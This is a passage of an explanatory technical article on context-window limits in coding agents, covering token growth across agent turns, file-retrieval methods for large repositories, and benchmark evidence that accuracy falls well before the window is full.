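# Context-window limits in repository-scale code tasks: why large codebases and long build logs make coding agents fail

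## What fills a coding agent's context window?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, issuing commands, reading the results and editing code until it has finished the task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a large project, source files, search results, test reports and build logs that may run to thousands of lines can quickly fill that space. An agent that runs out of room cannot make its next call, and accuracy can fall well before that point. Researchers disagree about how many of the failures on large codebases come from this limit.

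### Tokens and windows

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Those figures are for ordinary text. Hashes, file paths and similar strings in a build log usually break into shorter tokens, so a log tends to take more tokens than ordinary text of the same length.

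The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. It includes both input and output, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works. If the input nearly fills the window, the model has little room left to answer.

Most leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and OpenAI's *Compare models* gives the same total for the older GPT-5.6 family, including its smaller versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens. Google's Gemini 4 models have 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox, a secondary site, which adds that free users of the Gemini app get only 32,000. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have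 smaller windows. Google's Gemma 4 has 256,000 tokens, according to OraCore's *Gemma 4 brings 256K context to open models*. Older experiments often used models with smaller windows too. *The Complexity Trap* (2025), by Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, used models with windows of 122,000, 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

At four characters per token, a million tokens is about four million characters, or very roughly 100,000 lines of code. Many companies' codebases are far larger, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

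### The loop, and why the history goes out again each time

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the text of each call must contain all the task information the model needs. The harness, the program that runs the model's commands, assembles that text.

When a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file, Codex first sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use, a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions the user or the project has stored, the current directory, and the request. The model returns a command to print the README. Codex runs the command, appends the model's output (including its reasoning in encrypted form) and the file's contents to the original text, and sends everything back to the model. The model can then request an edit, and Codex appends the result in the same way. Bolin notes that this can go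 on for hundreds of tool calls on a single request.

The text that a command returns is tool output; research papers usually call it an observation. One model call, together with the command or commands it triggers, makes a turn, and all the turns on one task make a run, or in the papers a trajectory. (OpenAI's own usage differs: Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply as one turn.)

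OpenAI's API lets an agent refer to an earlier response instead of resending its text. Codex does not use this option, mainly so that OpenAI does not have to store the conversations of customers who have opted out of data retention. The option would reduce network traffic but would not save space in the context window, because the model still has to process the full history to produce its next step.

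Each call a coding agent makes contains the previous call plus a little more text. The provider avoids most of the repeated work with a prefix cache, which stores its processing of text it has already received. When a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses that processing and computes only the new part at the end. A change early in the text forces the provider to recompute everything after it. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that over 95% of an agent's input tokens on each turn come from the cache. Cached tokens are cheaper, but they take up as much of the window as any others.

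A run overflows when its next call would exceed the context window. The model's provider rejects the request and returns an error, as Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes for Pi, the company's coding agent. The harness must then shorten the history or start over.

### How fast the history grows

If nothing removes text along the way, the size of the context after turn t is

C(t) = S + (m₁ + o₁) + (m₂ + o₂) + … + (mₜ + oₜ)

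where S is the starting text, mᵢ the model's output on turn i and oᵢ the tool output on that turn. Take a run that starts at 15,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per turn. After 100 turns the context holds 15,000 + 100 × 1,500 = 165,000 tokens.

The number of tokens sent over the whole run is much larger, because each call carries everything before it. With a constant d tokens added per turn, T calls send

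T × S + d × T(T − 1)/2

tokens. For the example that is 1.5 million for the starting text, sent 100 times, plus 7.4 million for the accumulated history, or 8.9 million in all. The second term grows with the square of the run's length. Doubling the run to 200 turns not quite doubles the context, to 315,000 tokens, but multiplies the tokens sent by 3.7, to nearly 33 million.

If a 30,000-token build log arrives at turn 10, on top of the usual 1,500 tokens, the agent sends it again with each of the 90 remaining calls, which adds 2.7 million tokens to the total. The log makes up 15% of the final context but 23% of all tokens sent. The same log arriving at turn 90 would add only 300,000 tokens to the total, but it would take up just as much of the final context and bring the run just as close to overflow.

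Without intervention, the example run (excluding the log) would reach GPT-6 Astra's input limit after about 600 turns. It would fill the smallest window in the 2025 experiments, 122,000 tokens, after 71 turns.

Real runs are less regular. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu et al., 2026) traces a run in which GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, fixed a problem in the code of the Open Library website. Over 92 calls, the context reached 61,300 tokens and the agent sent a total of 4.0 million tokens. If the context had grown steadily from the harness's small starting text, the total would have been about 3 million, so the early turns probably added more than the later ones, as one would expect of an agent that reads around the code before changing it.

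### What the text consists of

The system prompt (the harness's standing instructions to the model) and the tool descriptions take up part of the window before the user types anything. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code sent about 12,800 tokens of this text, with 4,100 for instructions and 8,700 for descriptions of 18 tools. Codex sent about 11,400, with 6,100 for instructions and 5,300 for descriptions of 21 tools. A bare harness they wrote for comparison, with a single tool for running shell commands, needed 240. Much of the extra text concerned the user's experience, such as how to present data in a terminal.

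Projects and users then add more tokens. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative figures for a sample session, in which a project's instruction file takes 1,800 tokens, notes saved from earlier sessions take 680, and other items bring the total before the first request to 7,850. That total leaves out the built-in tools, and adding the 8,700 tokens measured for them gives about 16,500. This is close to the median starting context of 19,000 tokens that *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found in logs of everyday Claude Code and Codex use.

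This takes up a small, fixed part of a million-token window. The growth comes mostly from tool output. In the same sample session, the user's request to fix a login bug is 45 tokens long. The agent reads four files (6,900 tokens), searches the code for a name (600) and runs the tests (1,200). Those 8,700 tokens are about three quarters of what the task adds to the context. The model's analysis, edits and closing summary add 2,200. The rest is mostly text that the harness inserts automatically, such as project rules that load when the agent opens a matching file.

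Lindenbauer and colleagues put the share higher. In their preliminary experiments on 50 tasks, tool output made up around 84% of an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source research agent. The exact figure may not carry over, because the sample is small and from 2025, and the harness was much simpler than today's commercial ones. But in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that tool output was the largest part of the context in real users' runs of newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it kept growing as the work went on.

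In the benchmark runs that Park and colleagues studied, file reads produced the most tool output. They counted a line of output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens and used nothing from 36% of the outputs. This measure somewhat understates use, because an agent can learn from a line without quoting it (that a file is irrelevant, for instance). Even so, a good part of a typical context is probably text the agent no longer needs or never needed, which is why researchers have tried masking or summarizing old output.

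The harness also keeps adding text during a run. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analyzes a day of production traffic including 35,037 coding sessions, found that the harness's additions and side calls used both context space and computation. In the Claude Code sessions used in *TraceDance* (2026), a quarter of the messages sent to the model as user messages came from the harness, such as reminders and skill instructions.

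### How long runs get

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Three of them recur in this literature.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, each of which the agent must fix so that the project's tests pass.
- SWE-bench Pro is a later and harder set of the same kind, with longer tasks whose fixes usually touch several files.
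- Terminal-Bench gives the agent varied jobs to do through a command line, such as building software or configuring a system.

The newest models are no longer compared on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two other coding benchmarks, FrontierCode and FrontierSWE, but not SWE-bench. Much of the research on context still uses Terminal-Bench 2, while APIYI, a reseller of model access, cites version 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra.

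Park and colleagues ran all three with five models from 2026 and compared the runs with two public collections of real Claude Code and Codex sessions. These are FreeInference and the data set of *TraceLab* (2026), which covers 43 people and 357,161 model calls. The ranges below span the models' averages. Stronger models generally finished in fewer turns and with less text.

| Source of runs | Number of runs | Average length in tokens | Average model calls |
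|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,480 | 19,000–43,000 | 8–63 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,480 | 28,000–62,000 | 10–72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 740 | 23,000–50,000 | 11–62 |
| *TraceLab* (real use) | 4,265 | 99,000 | 84 |
| FreeInference (real use) | 14,036 | 140,000 | 87 |

A benchmark run ends after one task, but people at work tend to keep a session open for several, so the context still holds the history of earlier tasks. Real sessions also seem to add more text per step. If they start at around 15,000 tokens, the averages imply growth of about 1,000 tokens per call in *TraceLab* and 1,400 in FreeInference, near the 1,500 of the worked example. For recent models on SWE-bench, *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* found only about 350 tokens per turn, in runs with a median of 42 calls. A remedy that looks unnecessary on such short runs may still be useful in daily work.

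Some real sessions are shorter. The Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* ended at 62,309 tokens on average, after 52 tool calls, which is no more than the longest benchmark averages. Session length evidently depends on who contributes the sessions, and 43 people is a small group to generalize from.

The average per session also understates how much of the work happens at large context sizes, because long sessions contain more calls. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports that the median call in the *TraceLab* data had a context of 136,000 tokens. That is 13% of GPT-6 Astra's window, but larger than the smallest window that Lindenbauer and colleagues used a year earlier.

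## How much of a large codebase does an agent need to see, and how does it find it?

Most large projects do not fit in any current context window. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *STRATUM*, counted the tokens in the source, documentation and configuration files of six open-source projects. Django, a Python web framework, came to 6.2 million, nearly seven times the 922,000 tokens GPT-6 Astra accepts as input. The machine-learning library scikit-learn came to 4.8 million, the database Redis to 4.7 million and the core of the web framework Vue to 1.5 million. Only the two small Python libraries, Flask (270,000) and requests (150,000), would fit.

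A codebase's token count depends heavily on which files are included. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (Mishra, 2026) puts Django at 35.7 million tokens, Kubernetes at 112 million and TensorFlow at 1.13 billion. Those totals include data sets and compiled files, and Mishra estimated the tokens in every file above 50 kB from its size, at four bytes per token. Sehgal and colleagues' count is closer to what a programmer might read.

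### How much a change needs

An agent fixing one bug doesn't need most of this text. To estimate how much it needs, Sehgal and colleagues sampled up to 300 recent commits (saved changes) from each of Django, Flask and scikit-learn. They kept commits whose messages contained "fix", "bug" or "regression" and that changed at most 20 Python files, which left 752. The median fix changed two files. To approximate the code a programmer would want to see around the fix, they added every file that the changed files import and every file that imports them. In Django this came to 32 files and 114,532 tokens, or 2.7% of the project's Python code. In scikit-learn it was 24 files (4.6%) and in Flask two (9.9%).

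They conclude that the code for an ordinary fix fits in today's windows if the agent can find it. For Django, that code would take up about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's input limit, but would nearly have filled the 122,000-token window that Lindenbauer and colleagues used in 2025. The estimate may be too high because it includes many neighbouring files that have nothing to do with the bug, or too low because it omits configuration, documentation and test data, which a fix may depend on. The 20-file cap also excludes the largest changes.

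Harder tasks touch more code. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the average reference fix spans 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. This average is high by design, because the benchmark excludes tasks that need ten lines or fewer, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines. Even so, 4.1 files are not much to read. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) found that the files agents needed in 345 tasks drawn from real development work had a median length of 515 lines. At about ten tokens per line, 4.1 files of that length total roughly 21,000 tokens.

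For 287 of the tasks, Qin and Xie also marked the relevant lines. The median was 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file. Even an agent that opens the right files therefore loads around twenty times what it needs if it reads them in full.

Finding the right files is hard even when an agent needs only a few, because the code often doesn't show how files are linked. Sehgal and colleagues looked at 3,695 pairs of files that developers changed in the same commit. In 23.5% of the pairs, one file imports the other directly. Chains of imports of any length connect 52.0%, and matching tests to source files by name raises this only to 52.7%. The other 47.3% have no link that a program could read from the code, perhaps because the files implement opposite ends of one protocol or repeat the same logic. Broad commits count for more in this figure, since a commit that changes 20 files contributes 190 pairs and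 a two-file commit contributes one. The share of hidden links may be lower for a typical small fix.

### Ranking files by shared words

The simplest way to choose files is to rank them by the words they share with the bug report. The standard formula, BM25, gives each file the score

score = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

The sum runs over the words w in the report. f is the number of times the word occurs in the file, L is the file's length, and A is the average file length. IDF(w) is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer files. The constants k₁ and b are commonly 1.5 and 0.75. With those values, one occurrence in a file of average length adds 1 × IDF to the score, ten add 2.2 × IDF, and the total for a word never exceeds 2.5 × IDF. One occurrence in a file twice as long adds only 0.69 × IDF. A rare function name in a short file therefore scores well,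 while a common word such as "error" adds little however often it recurs.

*CodeGrep* (2026) describes a typical set-up for SWE-bench Verified. A program indexes a project's Python files and scores each one against the text of the issue, including any error trace. It adds a second score for words in the file's path, with double weight, and gives the agent the two highest-scoring files.

BM25 needs no language model and is good at matching exact names. It fails when the bug report and the code use different words. For example, a report that "login hangs" shares no words with a function called `acquire_session_lock`.

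### Ranking by similar meaning

Embedding search is meant to close that gap. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A program cuts every file into chunks and stores one vector per chunk in an index. When a query q arrives, the program embeds it too and returns the chunks c with the highest cosine similarity,

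cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The editor Cursor works this way, according to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), which also describes the method's weaknesses. Cutting files into fixed-size chunks can split a function or separate a method from its class. Following a dependency, such as from a class to the class it extends, requires an exact name, and a similarity search may return something that only has similar wording. In a large project, many chunks resemble one another, so the correct one can rank low in the results.

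An index also goes out of date. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on two models, using 17 cases from five Python libraries in which a commit had changed the arguments of a helper function. The models had to write a call to that function. Given only the old definition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. With no definition, neither model wrote an outdated call, but each got only one call right. Given both the old and the current definition, they wrote outdated calls in four and five cases.

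These models are small and old. The prompt also told them to rely on the retrieved code, and Weng and colleagues call the result an upper bound. A current agent would usually open the real file before editing and would see a test fail if it got the call wrong. The experiment does show that an outdated snippet can mislead a model in a way that a missing one does not, because the model has no reason to look further.

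Keeping an index current costs little money. Embedding all 15 repositories in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' study cost less than a dollar. Some updates can also be skipped. In a study of 8,936 updates to functions in ten projects, *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping functions whose text again matches the indexed version, for example after a developer undoes a change, saves up to 49.2% of the work at no risk. Keeping the index accurate while agents are editing is harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two agents can start from the same commit and have different unsaved edits, so an index that matches the commit may be wrong for both. It suggests running exact searches on the live files while the index rebuilds.

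### Maps and graphs of the code

A third approach uses the structure of the code. A program parses each file, records which functions and classes it defines and uses, and links the file to the files it depends on. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, ranks files on such a graph with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, and gives the model a repository map based on the ranking. A file ranks high if many other important files refer to it. A code graph extends this to individual functions, so an agent can look up what calls a function and what it calls.

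Qin and Xie compared these methods on their 345 tasks, which start from pull requests (proposed changes), review comments, failing tests and half-finished edits. Each method ranked all the files in the project, and the table shows the share of needed files that appeared in the first 20.

| Method | All tasks weighted equally | All 25 projects weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 44.5% | 43.2% |
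| Repository map | 63.3% | 46.2% |
| Embeddings (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Embeddings (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 70.3% | 61.9% |

The map did best on tasks that start from a failing test and ask for the file at fault. It placed 83.7% of those files in its first 20, against 79.7% for the larger embedding model. This is probably because the error output names the place where the symptom appeared, and references lead from there towards the cause. Combining the two rankings raised the figure to 88.0%. The combined ranking orders files by the sum of 1/(60 + rank) across the two lists.

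The map's advantage in the first column is less reliable than it appears because one project, the Go web framework Gin, supplied 88 of the 345 tasks. When every project counts equally, the map scores only slightly above BM25, while the embedding models are less affected.

Ranking among the first 20 is also a generous test, because 20 files of median length would take up around 100,000 tokens, and accuracy tends to fall as irrelevant text accumulates. When Qin and Xie allowed only 8,000 tokens, the best method showed at least part of 38% of the needed files. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a paper on "fixed-budget code context", reports that tuning a retriever to find as many relevant files as possible led to fewer resolved issues.

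### Letting the agent search

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mostly leave the search to the agent. It takes a name from the bug report and runs grep, a command that lists every line containing a given string. It reads the results, opens a promising file, finds another name there and searches again. This method needs no index, always searches the current files and follows exact names. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trained a model to search text collections this way, notes that grep is sensitive to wording and doesn't rank results by relevance. *RepoNav* (2026) adds that the agent has to work out a project's structure from raw command output. That output also stays in the context.

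Some harnesses therefore hand the searching to a sub-agent, a second agent that has its own context window and returns only a summary. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared this design with an agent that had an embedding index, a file reader and a directory listing. Both answered 720 questions about 15 Python projects with each of four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. A panel of three engineers graded a sample of 800 answers and agreed with it 84% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers.

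| Model | Embedding search | Grep search by a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% |

A correct answer cost $0.32 with embedding search and $0.74 with the sub-agent. Qwen3-235B used about 34,000 input tokens per question with embedding search and 761,000 with the sub-agent.

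The result may reflect problems with delegation more than problems with grep. Of the sub-agent design's 990 outright failures, 414 arose in the hand-off between the two agents, and in about nine out of ten of these the user still got a fluent, confident answer. If all 414 had succeeded, the design would have failed on 20.0% of questions, compared with 21.9% for embedding search. More than half the difference in the overall pass rate comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. All four models are older than the current leaders, and the study used LangChain's general-purpose harnesses, whereas Claude Code and Codex have their own. Embedding search also benefited because the projects did not change during the test.

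Other studies favour agents that explore. *SWE-Explore* tested how well different methods find the regions of code relevant to 848 issues from 203 projects, and agents clearly outperformed classical retrieval. The agents were good at finding the right files and differed mainly in how many of the relevant lines they covered. The benchmark's reference answers come from the code that successful agents consulted, which may favour methods that search as agents do. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found grep more accurate than embedding search in Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses, but the searches were over chat history, so it is weak evidence about code.

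The studies conflict less than they seem to. The system that did best in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' test was an agent that could query its index repeatedly and open files between queries, while *SWE-Explore* found that retrieval without an agent did worse. Both results fit an agent that searches in several steps and uses an index as one of its tools.

*Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an index helps a coding agent that already has grep, by running SuperCoder with its index on and off. The index combines embeddings, keyword ranking and a graph of function calls. On 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, each run three times with Claude Opus 4.7, the index raised the resolve rate from 41.9% to 50.4%. The first five files the agent turned to included at least one from the reference fix in 84.5% of runs with the index and 44.3% without it.

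OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on grep, reached 75.3% on that second measure. It had a resolve rate of 45.3%, and the difference from SuperCoder with the index was not statistically significant. So SuperCoder without its index searched worse than an agent with grep can, and adding an index to a better grep-based agent would probably gain less than 8.5 points. The study comes from SuperAGI, the company that makes SuperCoder. It does suggest that the index is worth its cost, since each solved task cost less with it than without it, and less than in OpenCode.

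Agents that search for themselves still often miss files they need. In Qin and Xie's logs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the agent opened none of the needed files in 27–35% of tasks. When it did open one, it usually did so by the second or third step. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the benchmark cannot list every useful file.

Tests on famous open-source projects probably make agents look better at finding code than they are. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the projects in SWE-bench Verified so that the code looked different but behaved the same. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of the agents' additional actions went into exploring and locating code. An agent that has seen Django in training can guess where to look, but it cannot do that in a company's private codebase, so an index may be more useful there.

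### Leaving files out

A harness can also exclude files before anything reads them. Mishra's filter gets each file's size from the operating system and skips files above 1 MB. The check takes less than 0.01 milliseconds per file, and across ten projects the filter removed 79.6% of the tokens on average. Much of the bulk is in very few files. In TensorFlow, for example, 0.5% of the files hold 94% of the bytes. A filter based on .gitignore, the list of files a project keeps out of version control, removed nothing because developers had committed the large data files on purpose.

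Mishra inspected the skipped files in three projects and found no source code that developers normally edit, though very large machine-generated source files would be an exception. A 50 kB limit removes 89.6% but is riskier. The longest needed file in Qin and Xie's benchmark has 10,218 lines, or about 400 kB at 40 characters a line.

The saving is partly theoretical, since few agents would load a database or a file of model weights anyway. Mishra also gives inconsistent totals for the ten projects, about 1.6 billion tokens in one place and 154 million in another. In a small trial of 18 tasks, CodeLlama-7B did much better with the filter (72% against 25%), but it is a weak model from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. In practice, the filter probably helps mainly with grep, where one matching line in a huge data file can fill the output.

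### Notes from earlier sessions

An agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Many developers therefore add a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, which the harness loads at the start. It often includes an overview of the directories, partly to help the agent navigate the codebase.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that notes about a repository, whether written by its developers or generated by a model, did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it touched a file that the real fix changed. The paper tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such notes. With GPT-5.1 mini, the number of steps went up, partly because the agent searched for and re-read notes that were already in its context. Generated notes lowered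 the success rate by 0.5 and 2 points on the two sets of tasks and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developers' own notes raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

A second test, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), gave similar results. It compared no notes, notes in every session and notes that the agent could look up. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53–56% and Codex 53–59% across the three conditions. With only 17 tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, but Khatri also read the near misses and found agents that had the right facts and still wrote faulty code. Notes did help in one project, where they warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, which the code does not show. Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per run with the warning and 3.7 times without it.

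Notes on specific findings may be more useful than overviews. Sehgal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet investigate eight real bugs in requests and Flask and save what it learned, including failed attempts. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, then diagnosed the same bugs in a fresh session. With the notes, Haiku named the faulty file in 21 of 24 trials, using a median of 43,300 input tokens. With only keyword search, it succeeded in 6 of 24 and used 196,600. Loading the whole project into the context window worked in 14 of 16 trials and used 164,400 tokens in a single call, but only because the two projects are small.

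Sonnet had solved all eight bugs, so its notes contained the answers. The experiment shows that one model's findings can be passed to another model in a different session, saving the second model a search. It did not test whether notes on one bug help with the next. STRATUM, the paper's proposed memory system, would also record which files developers have changed together, to help connect the 47% of pairs that imports cannot.

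### A bug two imports away

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that the spreadsheets made by `reports/export.py` show totals one cent too low. That file imports `billing/invoice.py`, which computes the totals and imports `money/rounding.py`. A function there, `quantize_amount`, cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. The fix is one line in a file that the report does not mention and that `export.py` does not import directly.

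BM25 would put `export.py` first, since its name is in the report, and probably its test file or `invoice.py` second. The file `rounding.py` may not contain the words "export", "totals" or "cent". If the agent received only the top two files, it would have to find `rounding.py` itself.

Embedding search has a better chance of finding the right code, because "one cent too low" is close in meaning to code about rounding. But a shop's codebase has a lot of rounding code, for taxes, discounts and currency conversion, and the search may rank those chunks above the right one. If someone added an argument to `quantize_amount` after the index was last updated, the agent would also see an outdated version of the function.

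An agent with grep would open `export.py`, see that the total comes from `invoice.py`, open that, and find `quantize_amount` in the third file. Reading all three in full, at the median length, takes about 15,000 tokens. The most likely mistake is to stop one file early and add a cent in `invoice.py`, which fixes the export but leaves the error everywhere else the rounding function is used. If the program chose its rounding function by a name in a configuration file, imports would not lead the agent to it.

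A file-level map is less precise than a call graph for following the two steps. In Django, about 30 files are one import away from a typical fix, and a second step could bring in hundreds, so the result depends on the ranking. A rounding function that half the shop's code uses would rank high, though. A call graph can list the functions that the export calls, with `quantize_amount` at distance two.

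The size filter might keep a 40 MB file of sample invoices from filling the results of the agent's first search for "total", but it cannot find the bug. An AGENTS.md file would help if its author had written that all amounts pass through `money/rounding.py`. A note from an earlier session that had traced the same bug would lead the agent straight to the line, but once someone has fixed the function, the note would send the next agent to a bug that no longer exists.

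## Why does accuracy fall before the window is full?

An agent can find the right files, load them with plenty of room to spare, and still get the fix wrong. One likely reason is that a model can't reliably handle as much text as its context window can hold. The window is a hard limit, and a call that exceeds it fails. The usable length is the longest input on which the model still does about as well as on a short one. Providers publish the window size but not the usable length, which depends on the task and on how large a drop in accuracy one accepts.

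Window size is also a poor guide to coding ability. Among the models listed in *ChainSWE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.1% on SWE-bench Pro with a 200,000-token window, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% with a million-token window.

To compare tests, we define a model's usable length as the longest tested input at which it keeps at least 80% of its accuracy on the shortest input. The 80% threshold is arbitrary.

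### Attention, position and near-matches

Researchers call the decline with length context rot, and they have proposed several causes.

One is that attention has more text to cover. Before writing each token, a model gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and draws most on the tokens with the largest weights. Suppose one relevant token has score s and N irrelevant tokens all score zero. The relevant token's weight is then

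e^s / (e^s + N)

With s = 10, the weight is 69% among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Keeping it at 69% among a million would require a score of 14.6. Real models run many such calculations in parallel, and training can teach them to score more sharply, so this example shows only why length might hurt accuracy. The studies below measured accuracy, not attention, so they can't confirm this explanation.

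The position of relevant material in the prompt may also matter. According to *CORVUS* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that language models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a million tokens of a project and varied the position of the files that needed editing. The model fixed 32% of bugs with those files at the front, 26% with them at the end and 28% with them in random places. Random placement did no worse than the end, which is not quite what the lost-in-the-middle effect predicts. The differences are also small for a test on about 100 tasks.

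Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding one sentence hidden in a long text and found that the sentence's position had no notable effect. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a stake in the subject. When the question and the hidden sentence stayed the same and only irrelevant text was added, accuracy fell, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Bug reports often have little in common with the code that causes the bugs.

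Accuracy fell further when the input contained near-matches to the answer. Chroma asked about the best writing advice from a college classmate and planted sentences about the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Code contains many near-matches, such as the rounding functions in the online shop's codebase, and an agent's history may also hold outdated copies of the file it is editing.

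Unrelated code seems less harmful, at least in small amounts. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on open models up to about 14,000 tokens of random code at the start of a run. The agents issued about as many read and search commands as they did without it, while relevant code of the same length cut those commands by about a third. The experiment measured how the agents searched but did not directly measure how well they fixed bugs.

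Models may also reason less when there is more to read. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b solved programming puzzles with and without extra material in the prompt, and both wrote much shorter reasoning with it. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was nearly 3.6 times shorter when the puzzle came as part of a longer conversation.

### LongCodeBench

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement on code, is now dated, but it clearly shows accuracy falling before the window is full. Its two tests are built from real GitHub projects, with inputs of 32,000 to a million tokens.

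The bug-fixing test has 600 tasks, 100 at each of six lengths. Each prompt contains an issue, the files that the real fix changed, and enough random files from the same project to reach the chosen length. The model has one chance to write a patch, which is checked by running the project's tests. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
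| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29% to 3% as the input grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Rando and colleagues give its window as 256,000 tokens, so the 3% figure comes from inputs that filled or nearly filled it. But the success rate had already fallen by a third at 64,000 tokens. The model's usable length on this test was 32,000 tokens, an eighth of its window. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate held steady up to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of its window.

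The other test has 443 multiple-choice questions about how a project's code works, with the whole project in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%. Most models' scores barely declined as the prompt grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% at 32,000 tokens and 66.6% at 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.2% to 69.8% at a million tokens, while GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6% to 80.0%. The clearest exception was the small Qwen2.5-14B, which dropped from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at a million.

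The same model could have a shorter usable context length for repairs than for questions. Answering a multiple-choice question only requires recognizing the right option, but a patch has to reproduce the old code exactly and change it correctly, and a single mistake makes the repair fail. Repairs are therefore more sensitive to any loss of precision.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of length. The tasks differ from column to column, and the million-token tasks come from only seven projects, compared with twelve for the 32,000-token tasks, so some of the fall in accuracy may reflect harder bugs. Something other than length, perhaps the patch format, also seems to have limited GPT-4.1, which fixed 1% of bugs at every length up to 512,000 tokens even though it answered 80% of questions about million-token projects.

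### Every needed file in 64,000 tokens

A newer experiment, reported in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a 64,000-token input for each. The inputs combined pieces of the project ranked with BM25 and any file that the real fix changed, so the input always contained everything that had to be edited. The models had one chance to write a patch. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none.

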